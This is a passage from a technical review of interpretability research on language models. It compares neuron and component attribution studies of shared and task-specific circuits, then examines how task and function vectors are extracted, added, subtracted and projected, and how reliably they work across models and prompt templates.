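Li and Subramani have run the most direct test of a split into shared and exclusive parts. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the task about two people, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the top 10% of units by attribution score. The task's set then consisted of the units on the lists of at least half the examples. They did all of this twice, once with heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with neurons. Their measure of consistency, which they call reuse, is the average proportion of an example's list that belongs to the task's set:

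$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Here $C_i$ is the list for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's set. Each cell below gives the result for EAP-IG, then for RelP.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse between examples of a task | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Average Jaccard index between tasks | 0.56, about 0.38 | at most 0.12 in any model |
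| Average necessity | 0.56, 0.11 | 0.49, 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |

Examples of a task use mostly the same heads and MLP blocks, but so do examples of other tasks, and ablating another task's set of these components does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. The neurons used vary a great deal between examples of a task, but ablating the few that recur harms that task far more than others. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions, with slightly larger specificity gaps for neurons.

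The result for heads and MLP blocks is less surprising given how few there are. Gemma 2 2B has 234, so each example's list has 24 entries. With EAP-IG, between 20 and 24 of these are MLP blocks on average, out of only 26 in the model. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 share at least 18, whatever the tasks. Ablating such a set also removes most of the model's MLPs, and the model could perform few tasks without them. In this model, at least, the high overlap and low specificity reflect the size of the units more than how the tasks are related.

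The addition set in Gemma 2 2B has 851 neurons, and the sets for the other five tasks have 2,438 on average. Random sets of these sizes would share about 9 of the model's 239,616 neurons. The real sets share 25, which is more than expected by chance but only 3% of the addition set. A tendency for important neurons to gather in the same layers might account for much of this overlap.

Li and Subramani then divided each pair of tasks into a shared core, an A-only set and a B-only set, and ablated these separately:

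$$S_A \cap S_B, \qquad S_A \setminus S_B, \qquad S_B \setminus S_A$$

If the method worked, ablating the shared core would harm both tasks and ablating the A-only set would harm only task A. Ablating the shared core caused the largest drop for every task except addition. The A-only sets mostly failed, because ablating them damaged other tasks at least as much as their own. For Boolean logic, the colour questions and the task about two people, ablating them also did little more harm than ablating random sets of the same size. The A-only sets succeeded only for addition, where ablating them removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

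Li and Subramani suggest that the other exclusive parts are either noise from the attribution method or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone. Their criterion for separating shared from exclusive parts may also have contributed. In this experiment, a part belonged to a task's set only if it appeared on the lists of all 1,000 examples. An MLP block on every list for task A and on 999 of the lists for task B therefore counts as exclusive to A, although both tasks depend on it almost equally.

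They ran this experiment only on heads and MLP blocks because of the same rule. Hardly any neuron appears on the list of every example of even one task, so the neuron sets and their intersections are nearly empty at this threshold, which leaves almost nothing to ablate. If a neuron has to appear on the lists of only half the examples, the shared cores contain between 25 and 200 neurons on average, depending on the model and the task. Researchers could ablate cores of that size, although 25 neurons may be too few to have a visible effect.

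### Neurons shared within a domain

Of the six tasks, only the two sets of science questions had much in common, and only their neuron sets overlapped substantially. A larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), suggests that related tasks do share neurons. It compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks were grouped into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, because neuroscientists associate each with a different network in the human brain.

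Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues used gradients to score each neuron at the final token, summed its scores over all of a task's examples, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. The sets for two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks using only these overlaps largely recovered the four domains.

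Both figures are well above chance, since two random lists of this length would have an index of about 0.05%. Even tasks in different domains therefore share some neurons. But an index of 12.9% means that two tasks from the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons.

To test the lists causally, Han and colleagues ran the model on one task while setting the neurons in another task's list to the values they take on the altered problem. They never tested a task's own list on that task.

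| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The difference in lost accuracy is statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. This is good evidence of specificity, because lists of the same length from other domains make a demanding control. The size of the losses is harder to interpret, because setting a neuron to its value on the altered problem both removes its usual contribution and adds evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9% to 8.0% when Han and colleagues used average values instead, and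 to 6.2% when they used zeros. The pattern across domains remained, but the model can evidently do most of these tasks without the neurons.

Similar prompts could also produce overlap within a domain. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a third case. Han and colleagues found that belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for four measures of prompt similarity. The effect was much weaker when they measured similarity with a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences (0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three), so similar prompts may account for part of the overlap.

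GPT-2, a small, old model, can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. Its neuron lists separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. If the datasets alone produced the four groups, all four should have appeared in GPT-2 as well.

These experiments ablate whole lists of neurons, not the intersection of two lists. If ablating the list for symbolic addition impairs verbal addition, the neurons on both lists may be responsible, but so may neurons on the symbolic list that narrowly missed the cut-off for the verbal list. Ablating the shared neurons and the symbolic-only neurons separately would show how much each group contributes.

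### How lists can be specific but inconsistent

Han and colleagues' finding that lists of neurons distinguish domains well is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that examples of a single task have few neurons in common, because the studies measured different things. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all examples, so a neuron that scores 10 on a tenth of the examples and zero on the rest ranks as high as one that scores 1 on every example. Li and Subramani would exclude the first neuron because it matters on far fewer than half of the examples.

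Two tasks can thus share neurons that most of their examples don't use. A neuron that matters only for sums ending in 7 could make the lists for both symbolic and verbal addition, because both tasks include such sums. An experimenter who tried only 12 + 13 would miss it. An intersection of summed lists may be a collection of narrow mechanisms used by different examples, rather than one mechanism used by all of them.

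Both studies also found that neuron lists are much more specific than chance, and Li and Subramani found that the minority of neurons that recur matter. In Gemma 2 2B, a task's set contains on average less than 1% of the neurons, and ablating it reduced the model's accuracy on addition to zero.

Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between addition and Boolean logic, which is harder to reconcile with Han and colleagues' results. Both tasks would count as formal reasoning for Han and colleagues, whose formal tasks overlap by 14.2% on average. That average includes many near-duplicates, since nine of the 20 formal tasks are kinds of arithmetic, and it comes from much larger models. Four of Li and Subramani's five models got only 57% to 72% of the Boolean problems right, where guessing would get half. If a model can't really do a task, as with GPT-2 and reasoning, there may be no shared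 neurons to find. Measuring reuse on the 46 tasks would show whether larger models are more consistent from one example to the next.

### The neurons shared by three formats of arithmetic

Naganna and colleagues intervened on an intersection of neuron sets. For each arithmetic operation, they ranked the neurons in every layer from 16 upwards separately for symbols, word problems and code. They used gradients to choose 2,000 candidates per layer, then patched each candidate to measure its effect directly. They took the top $k$ neurons per layer for each format and kept those on all three lists.

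The Jaccard index of the three lists was highest when $k$ was about 50 to 100, and declined for longer lists. Random lists overlap more as they grow, so the decline suggests that the top-ranked neurons are common to the formats, while those lower down are increasingly specific to one.

To test sufficiency, Naganna and colleagues replaced all the other MLP neurons in these layers with average values. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons recovered nearly all of the model's performance when $k$ was between about 100 and 500. Multiplication and division improved more gradually. To test necessity, they ablated only the shared neurons. Performance fell rapidly, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and the first 16 layers stayed intact throughout, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation. The experiments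 measured only arithmetic, so some of the shared neurons may help the model give any short answer, numerical or not.

Naganna and colleagues also tested problems that the model solved in one format but got wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. With $k$ at about 50, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

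For division, however, copying from code to symbols worked less well as $k$ grew. Naganna and colleagues suggest that the larger intersections included neurons whose activations are specific to code and interfere with reading out the answer in symbols. If that is right, these neurons are important in all three formats but don't do the same thing in each, so a neuron can be on every list without being part of a shared component.

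Naganna and colleagues conclude that errors in one format come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit, not from different circuits, but their results don't quite establish this. They trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the residual stream, and in Llama 3 8B it became reliable at layer 19. Most of the copied activations come from that layer or later, so copying them may simply carry the finished answer into the failed run. That would correct the error even if the two formats had reached their answers by different routes. The experiment does show that later layers can use the shared neurons' activations from either format, which an overlap between neuron lists could not show.

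### Neurons shared by two, three or four vision-language tasks

If the intersection of two lists contains what two tasks share, the intersection of four lists might contain the most important neurons. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) tested neurons from four tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which take both images and text. The tasks were answering questions about an image, reading the text in it, writing a caption, and matching images with descriptions. All four used the same images, so differences between the lists could not come from different pictures.

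They ranked neurons by how much each one's direct contribution to the right answer fell when they disrupted the attention heads most important for the task. They selected the top 1% for each task and grouped these neurons by which tasks they had been selected for. Then they suppressed one group at a time.

Neurons on several lists generally mattered more than neurons on only one, especially when one of the lists was for answering questions. But the most damaging group was usually one shared by two tasks rather than all four. Captioning was an exception. Wang and colleagues suspected this was because all their images contained text, which drew in neurons related to reading. After they removed the text from the images, the most damaging group for captioning was also one shared by two tasks, captioning and answering questions.

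There are two reasons to be cautious about this ranking. The comparison used the most damaging of several possible pairs, but only one group is common to all four tasks, so the pairs had more chances to produce a large effect. A larger group can also do more damage simply because it contains more neurons. Still, the finding fits with how intersections behave. Each additional list removes neurons that only some of the tasks need, as well as neurons that its scoring missed. The neurons left after four lists may be general but too small a part of any one task to matter much.

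### Cut-offs and controls

How much two tasks seem to share depends heavily on the length of the neuron lists. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with four cut-offs. The last column gives the index expected for two random lists of the same length.

| Neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
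| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

A claim that two tasks share a certain fraction of their neurons means little without the cut-off used to select them. Tasks from the same domain overlap more than five times as much as tasks from different domains with the shortest lists, but only 1.4 times as much with the longest. Ablation also became less specific with longer lists in the one model where Han and colleagues varied the cut-off. The loss on tasks in other domains rose from about 1% to nearly 17%, while the loss within a domain rose from 15% to 43%. The specificity gap that Li and Subramani measured for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they kept the top 30% of each example's neurons instead of the top 10%.

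Set differences are even more sensitive to the cutoff. If the lists hold 459 neurons each, a neuron that ranks 459th for capitalising and 460th for repeating counts as specific to capitalising. A researcher could guard against this by subtracting a much longer list for repeating, so that a neuron counts as specific only if it ranks high for capitalising and low for repeating.

Ablations also need a control of the same size. Li and Subramani studied OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and MLP blocks. Late in training, ablating the set for the colour questions greatly reduced the model's accuracy on them, but in one test ablating a random set of the same size reduced it just as much.

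For neuron sets, a random control is too easy to beat. When Wang and colleagues suppressed a random 1% of LLaVA's neurons, its performance on questions about images fell by less than 1%, compared with 27% when they suppressed the top-ranked neurons. Most neurons contribute little to any given prompt, so suppressing almost any set chosen for its importance will do more harm than suppressing a random one. A better test of whether the intersection of the repeating and capitalising sets is special would compare it with equally many neurons from $S_{\text{rep}} \setminus S_{\text{cap}}$ and $S_{\text{cap}} \setminus S_{\text{rep}}$, matched by layer and attribution score. If ablating these also damages both tasks, the neurons in the intersection are no more shared than the ones outside it.

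## Adding and subtracting task vectors

A list of neurons records which ones matter for a task, but not how active they are or which way they push the output. A task vector includes that information. Researchers can add or subtract two task vectors coordinate by coordinate, without choosing a cut-off, then inject the result into the model to see its effect.

### Two ways to extract a task vector

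Two research groups published extraction methods in October 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the residual stream at the arrow between a word and its answer. To get a vector for capitalising, a researcher gives the model some examples $S$, such as "bread → Bread, river → River", then an unrelated word $x'$ and a final arrow. The task vector is the residual stream at that arrow after layer $L$:

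$$\theta = h_L(\rightarrow \mid S, x')$$

The researcher then runs the model on a new word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaces the stream at the arrow after layer $L$ with $\theta$. $\theta$ can't contain the answer, because it comes from a run without the new word. If the model capitalises the word, $\theta$ must have supplied the task.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers in seven models. The injected vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples, while runs with neither examples nor a vector reached only 10% to 20%. A vector could also override the examples in a prompt. When the examples showed the past tense but the vector came from prompts showing the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

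Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from attention heads alone. For each head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they averaged its output at the final token over prompts that demonstrate task $t$. Call this average $\bar a^t_{\ell j}$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated anything, and put the average back into that one head. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

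$$\text{effect}_{\ell j} = P(y \mid \text{head } \ell j \text{ set to } \bar a^t_{\ell j}) - P(y)$$

They averaged this effect over all tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar a^t_{\ell j}$$

Here $A$ is the set of chosen heads. It is the same for every task, which makes the vectors easier to compare than if each task had its own heads.

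Todd and colleagues add the function vector to the residual stream at the prompt's final token, about a third of the way through the model. On six tasks, including capitalising and translating into French, this raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. Adding the average residual stream instead of the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues' better results with the residual stream come from replacing the stream at the arrow rather than adding to it, so the two extraction methods are not interchangeable.

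### Making a fourth vector from three

Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors can be combined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item (Italy), copy the last (France), give the capital of the first (Rome) or give the capital of the last (Paris). They extracted vectors for the first three of these tasks and built one for the fourth:

$$v^*_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

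This should work if each vector is a sum of a part $c$ common to all the tasks, a part that selects an item, and a part that says what to do with it. The unwanted parts then cancel:

$$(c + \text{last} + \text{copy}) + (c + \text{first} + \text{capital}) - (c + \text{first} + \text{copy}) = c + \text{last} + \text{capital}$$

They repeated the experiment with operations other than finding a capital. The table covers six of the eight. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent with ten examples, then with a function vector extracted directly from the composite task, then with the combined vector.

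| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | 91, 64, 76 | 94, 63, 70 | 99, 93, 95 |
| Country to capital | 32, 15, 60 | 86, 73, 37 | 81, 91, 94 |
| Present to past tense | 89, 18, 29 | 96, 22, 24 | 98, 93, 94 |
| Singular to plural | 90, 28, 29 | 89, 43, 53 | 98, 69, 69 |
| Antonym | 25, 2, 7 | 53, 26, 17 | 67, 43, 47 |
| English to French | 45, 16, 6 | 75, 32, 12 | 84, 13, 17 |

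Across all eight operations and three models, the combined vector did at least as well as the direct one in 20 of 24 cases. This is good evidence that selecting a word and transforming it are separable, at least for some tasks. But the combined vector does not simply reconstruct the direct one, since it was four times as accurate for capitals in GPT-J.

The failures have different causes. Llama 2 70B translates the last item well when given examples, but badly with either the directly extracted vector or the combined one. Since even the direct vector can't make the model do the task, the arithmetic doesn't explain this failure. In Llama 2 13B, the direct vector for capitals works, but the model gets only half as many answers right with the combined one, so the error comes from the arithmetic. The same sum works in the 70B model, so vector arithmetic has to be tested for each task and each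 model.

### Sums in vision-language models

In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) tried a simpler sum in models that take both images and text. Each basic task concerns one attribute of the objects in an image: shape, colour, material, size or position. Each composite task concerns two, as when the model has to judge "red cube" instead of "cube". They extracted a vector for each basic task from the last text token, added the two vectors, and injected their sum into the model.

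In IDEFICS-8B, the summed vectors averaged 66.5% accuracy over the ten pairs of attributes in computer-generated scenes. Vectors extracted directly from the composite tasks averaged 68.5%, and randomly paired attribute vectors averaged 38.6%. Sums of three vectors also beat random sums on all four tasks tested, although for shape, colour and position the sum reached only 52%, against 77% for the vector extracted directly from that task.

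Adding task vectors worked less well in the other two models. On one task that combines shape and colour, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 73% with the direct vector and 50% with the sum, and LLaVA-1.5-7B had the weakest results of the three. Shi and colleagues note that these differences follow the models' general ability at the tasks. Summing might therefore fail in a model because its task vectors are already poor.

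### Subtracting the shared part

To see what subtraction does, suppose that task vectors have only three coordinates. The first stands for copying, the second for a change of case and the third for French. (Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and nobody knows in advance which directions play these roles.) The vector for capitalising is (3, 1, 0), the one for translating is (3, 0, 1), and the one for copying is (3, 0, 0). Subtracting the copying vector from the capitalising vector isolates the change of case:

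$$(3,1,0) - (3,0,0) = (0,1,0)$$

A researcher without a copying vector might subtract the mean of the two tasks instead, on the theory that whatever they share will survive the averaging. The mean is (3, 0.5, 0.5), so

$$(3,1,0) - (3,0.5,0.5) = (0,0.5,-0.5)$$

The copying part is gone, but the remainder mixes the two tasks. Adding it to a run would push the model towards capitals at half strength and also away from French. The same subtraction for translating gives the opposite vector, (0, −0.5, 0.5). The two remainders therefore lie along one line, even though each task has its own separate specific part.

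Averaging over more tasks reduces the problem. If each of $n$ task vectors is a shared part $s$ plus a specific part $u_i$, then

$$v_i - \bar v = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) u_i - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} u_j$$

Subtracting the mean of ten task vectors from one of them leaves 90% of that task's own part and −10% of each other task's part. But if five of the ten are translation tasks, the mean contains half of what the translation vectors have in common. Subtracting the mean then removes only half of this common part from the translation vectors, and also subtracts half of it from the other five vectors, which never contained it.

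With the toy vectors, a plain sum of capitalising and translating gives (6, 1, 1), which contains copying twice. Todd and colleagues' formula subtracts the copying vector once, leaving (3, 1, 1). Shi and colleagues did not subtract anything, so whatever their prompts have in common was added twice.

A large shared part also raises the cosine similarity between task vectors. For example, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9, even though their specific parts are orthogonal. In the IDEFICS-8B layers that Shi and colleagues examined, the correct sum had a similarity of 0.74 to 0.83 with the directly extracted vector, but random sums reached 0.62 to 0.71. In LLaVA, the correct sum's similarity was higher, at 0.86 to 0.90, yet composition worked worst in that model.

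### What subtraction assumes

The subtraction above isolates the change of case only because the example satisfies several conditions that real vectors may not.

Subtraction works only if the model represents capitalising as copying plus something else. If the model instead gets from "house" to "House" by a memorised association, the capitalising vector might be (0, 2, 0), which contains no copying. Subtracting the copying vector would then give (−3, 2, 0), which pushes the model away from copying. Even a correct remainder may work only in a prompt that demonstrates repeating, where the mechanism shared by both tasks is already active. Subtraction also assumes that both tasks use the same amount of copying. Projection relaxes this assumption by adjusting how much it removes.

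The two vectors must come from the same layer and the same position, since a direction that marks a change of case at layer 9 may mean something else at layer 20. Function vectors relax this condition by summing the outputs of heads from several layers. Todd and colleagues justify this on the grounds that all the heads write to the same residual stream, so nearby layers share much of their coding. They checked this on GPT-J by adding each head's output at its own layer instead of adding the whole sum at a single layer. When the prompts contained no examples, results were about the same for most tasks, but worse for translation into French and better for the past tense.

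The baseline must also contain only the shared part. Repeating a word might involve a signal to leave it unchanged, which capitalising lacks. If a fourth coordinate represents that signal, the copying vector is (3, 0, 0, 1) and the remainder becomes (0, 1, 0, −1). Adding this remainder to a repeating prompt promotes the change of case and also cancels the signal to leave the word unchanged. The experiment would appear to succeed, but part of the effect would come from suppressing repetition.

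A baseline can also contain too little of the shared part. Some researchers subtract the activations from prompts whose examples have wrong answers. Shuffling the answers in the capitalising examples might give "bread → River, river → House". These prompts keep the layout and capital letters but break the link between each word and its answer. Subtracting their vector could therefore remove some of the capitalisation and leave the copying, nearly the reverse of subtracting a copying vector.

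### When the order of operations matters

Vector addition gives the same result in any order, but many operations don't. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, used this fact to prove a limit on what sums of vectors can do. Their small networks represented each task as a vector and adapted to a new task by transforming that vector. In one set of experiments, the tasks were polynomials, and the transformations included adding a constant and multiplying by a constant.

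Suppose that adding 1 to any polynomial corresponds to adding a fixed vector $m_{+1}$ to its representation, and that doubling it corresponds to adding $m_{\times 2}$. Starting from the polynomial $x$ and adding 1 before doubling gives $2(x+1) = 2x + 2$, while doubling first gives $2x + 1$. But the sums are identical:

$$f_x + m_{+1} + m_{\times 2} = f_x + m_{\times 2} + m_{+1}$$

The network would have the same representation for two different polynomials, so at least one answer would be wrong. Multiplying by a matrix as well as adding a vector avoids this. If the network represents a polynomial by its constant term and its coefficient of $x$, doubling multiplies both numbers by 2, and adding 1 changes only the constant. Starting from (0, 1), adding 1 and then doubling correctly gives (2, 2), while doubling first correctly gives (1, 2).

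The same limit applies to task vectors in a language model. Capitalising the first letter of "house" and then reversing the word gives "esuoH", but reversing it first gives "Esuoh". Adding the two task vectors at one layer can produce at most one of these answers, whatever the later layers compute. A researcher could instead extract a single vector from examples of the order they want. Adding the two vectors at different layers might also help, since the model would process the first before it received the second.

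The successful sums described so far don't test this limit, because the order of the steps doesn't change their results. An object is a red cube whichever attribute the model checks first, and picking the last country in a list and naming its capital gives the same answer as naming every capital and picking the last.

### Why an antonym vector can work

Another argument from arithmetic seems to rule out a task vector for antonyms. In some models of word meaning, fixed offsets between word embeddings capture relations such as that between a country and its capital. Suppose that adding an offset $v$ to the embedding of "big" gave "small". Since "big" is also the antonym of "small", adding $v$ again would have to lead back to "big":

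$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

Adding a constant offset for antonymy twice would have to return the original word, so the offset would have to be zero. An offset of zero changes nothing, so no constant offset can represent antonymy. Yet adding Todd and colleagues' antonym vector gave GPT-J an accuracy of 48.2% without examples. In the ordinary sentence "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", adding the vector raised the rate at which GPT-J produced the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

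These results don't contradict the proof, because the function vector is not an offset from one word to another. The researchers add it at the end of the prompt, and the later layers combine it with information about the query word to find an answer. If the vector simply moved the output towards the right word, adding it in the last layers should work as well as adding it earlier. Instead, its effect fell to almost nothing when they added it about two thirds of the way through the model.

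Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors merely promote a set of likely answers. They built substitute vectors that favour the same 100 words when converted directly into output probabilities. On the task of capitalising words, accuracy fell from 70.5% with the function vector to 5.7% with the substitute. On the task of naming capital cities, it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so a bias towards the names of capital cities may account for much of that vector's effect.

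The antonym argument applies to word offsets but not to task vectors, because later layers can compute what an offset can't. But when the order of the tasks matters, later layers can't recover it from the sum of their vectors, because the sum is the same in any order.

### Which mappings one vector can carry

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter limit. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single example, a weighted average of the examples in the prompt that produced the vector. They derived this from simplified transformers, with linear attention and no MLPs, that learn to infer a matrix $W$ from pairs of vectors $x_i$ and $y_i = Wx_i$.

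If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the weighted averages of the inputs and outputs, such a network estimates $W$ from the one averaged example and predicts

$$\hat y \propto \bar y\,(\bar x \cdot x)$$

This amounts to replacing $W$ with a rank-one matrix, whose outputs all lie along $\bar y$. Such a matrix can swap two vectors $x$ and $y$ only if they are identical or exact opposites. If it sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both must lie along $\bar y$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$. This must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

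Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama 7B with tasks that map in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C". The accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Task | Vector, each direction alone | Vector, both directions mixed | Examples, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 91, 99 | 55 | 100 |
| English and Italian | 78, 74 | 47 | 70 |
| Singular and plural | 78, 89 | 51 | 76 |
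| Copying | – | 98 | 100 |
| Antonyms | – | 73 | 83 |

The pattern fits the conjecture if antonyms count as vectors pointing in opposite directions. Taken literally, however, the conjecture rules out tasks that task vectors can perform. A network whose outputs all lie along one direction couldn't send France to Paris and Italy to Rome, yet one-way task vectors do this well. It also couldn't step through the days of the week, because seven steps must return to the starting day, which requires $c^7 = 1$ and makes all seven days identical. But in GPT-J, Todd and colleagues' "next item" vector turned Sunday into Monday and December into January.

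The failures on two-way tasks may have a simpler explanation. A vector from mixed examples may combine "make it upper case" with "make it lower case" without specifying which to apply. This would explain why, as Dong and colleagues report, the model tends to produce the right letter but is inconsistent about its case. They also inserted several task vectors, one at each arrow of a prompt with examples. On two-way tasks in Llama 13B, this improved on a single vector by only one to two percentage points.

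### Reliability across models

Most of the early results come from a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested both extraction methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, using up to 36 models from 14 families. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given share of that accuracy.

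| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Hendel and colleagues' task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

All three rows use the best layer for each combination, and the second also uses the best strength and number of heads, so these figures are optimistic. Even with the best settings, a function vector recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of cases. Translating from English was especially difficult. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that explained why some models respond and others don't.

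The settings that work also differ between tasks, which is a problem for subtraction. On the capitals task in one version of Mistral 7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and kept improving up to 512. Translation from English likewise needed more heads than most other tasks. The best layer also varied widely across tasks and models. If copying works best with 16 heads at one layer and translation with 128 at another, any shared setting will weaken at least one of the two vectors even before subtraction.

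### Reliability across prompt templates

A vector that represents a task should work however the researcher words the prompt. Todd and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with 20 other prompt layouts. Given no examples, the model averaged 40.0% accuracy with the function vector and 6.2% without it, compared with 57.5% and 5.5% in the original layout. Most of the effect carried over, though it varied considerably between layouts.

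Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a larger test with 12 tasks, eight templates per task and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. His vectors are the average residual stream after correct examples minus the average after incorrect ones. He calls them function vectors, although they are not sums of head outputs. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, changing the template made little difference for most tasks where the vector worked at all:

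| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Capitalise | 41.3% | 34.8% |

Every template names its task. A test prompt might read "The past tense of walk is", so the vector isn't the only source of information about the task. Vectors also worked best on the tasks that a model could already do without them. They still raised accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points on average, depending on the model, so they must contribute something that the wording alone does not. But these results are weaker evidence for a portable representation of the task than success on a prompt containing only a word and an arrow.

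The results depended more on the model than on the template. Capitalising reached 86.5% in the instruction-tuned Gemma model but only 3.0% in the base Mistral model. A study of what capitalising shares with copying could therefore find a usable vector to subtract from in one model but not in another.

Nadaf also checked whether vectors from different templates transfer better when they point in similar directions. The correlation between their cosine similarity and the accuracy after transfer ranged from −0.20 to 0.13 across the six models. Once he accounted for the task, similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. How well a vector worked on its own template predicted accuracy after transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

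## Splitting one task vector and finding what two share

Projection measures how much of one vector lies along another before removing it, so unlike subtraction it doesn't assume that two task vectors contain equal amounts of what they share. Given a direction $d$, it splits a task vector $v$ into a part along $d$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

$$v = \frac{d \cdot v}{d \cdot d}\, d + r$$

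### Choosing a direction and a metric

In the toy coordinates used earlier, the three numbers stand for copying, a change of case and French. If the capitalising vector is (3, 1, 0) and the copying vector is (2, 0, 0), subtracting the second from the first leaves (1, 1, 0), which still contains some copying. Projecting the capitalising vector onto the copying vector gives 1.5 times the copying vector, or (3, 0, 0). Subtracting that instead leaves (0, 1, 0), which contains only the change of case.

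The result of projection depends on the direction removed. A researcher without a copying vector might project out the mean of the capitalising and translating vectors, hoping that it represents what they share. For (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), this leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) for capitalising, the same mixture of case and French that subtracting the mean produced. Even with the right direction, projection removes too much if the task-specific part has a component along it. If the change of case were (1, 1, 0), the capitalising vector would be (4, 1, 0), and projecting out copying would leave (0, 1, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

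The result also depends on how we measure lengths and angles. A metric is a matrix $G$ that gives some differences more weight than others, and it changes the amount of $d$ that projection removes:

$$\text{coefficient of } d = \frac{d^\top G v}{d^\top G d}$$

Let $v$ be (3, 1) and $d$ be (1, 1). Ordinary projection of $v$ onto $d$ gives a coefficient of 2 and a remainder of (1, −1). If the first coordinate counts four times as much, perhaps because later layers respond to it more strongly, the coefficient is 2.6 and the remainder is (0.4, −1.6). In both cases, the multiple of $d$ and the remainder add up to $v$.

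### Task recognition and task learning

*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026) used projection to split the vector for a single task. It studied classification, where the model has to answer with one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The model has to recognise which labels are possible, which Pan and colleagues (2023) called task recognition, and work out which one fits the input, which they called task learning.

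Horiba and colleagues built a direction for each from the model's output vectors. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and its dot product with the final residual stream gives the token's logit. If $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the output vectors of the $K$ labels and $y$ is the right one, the directions are

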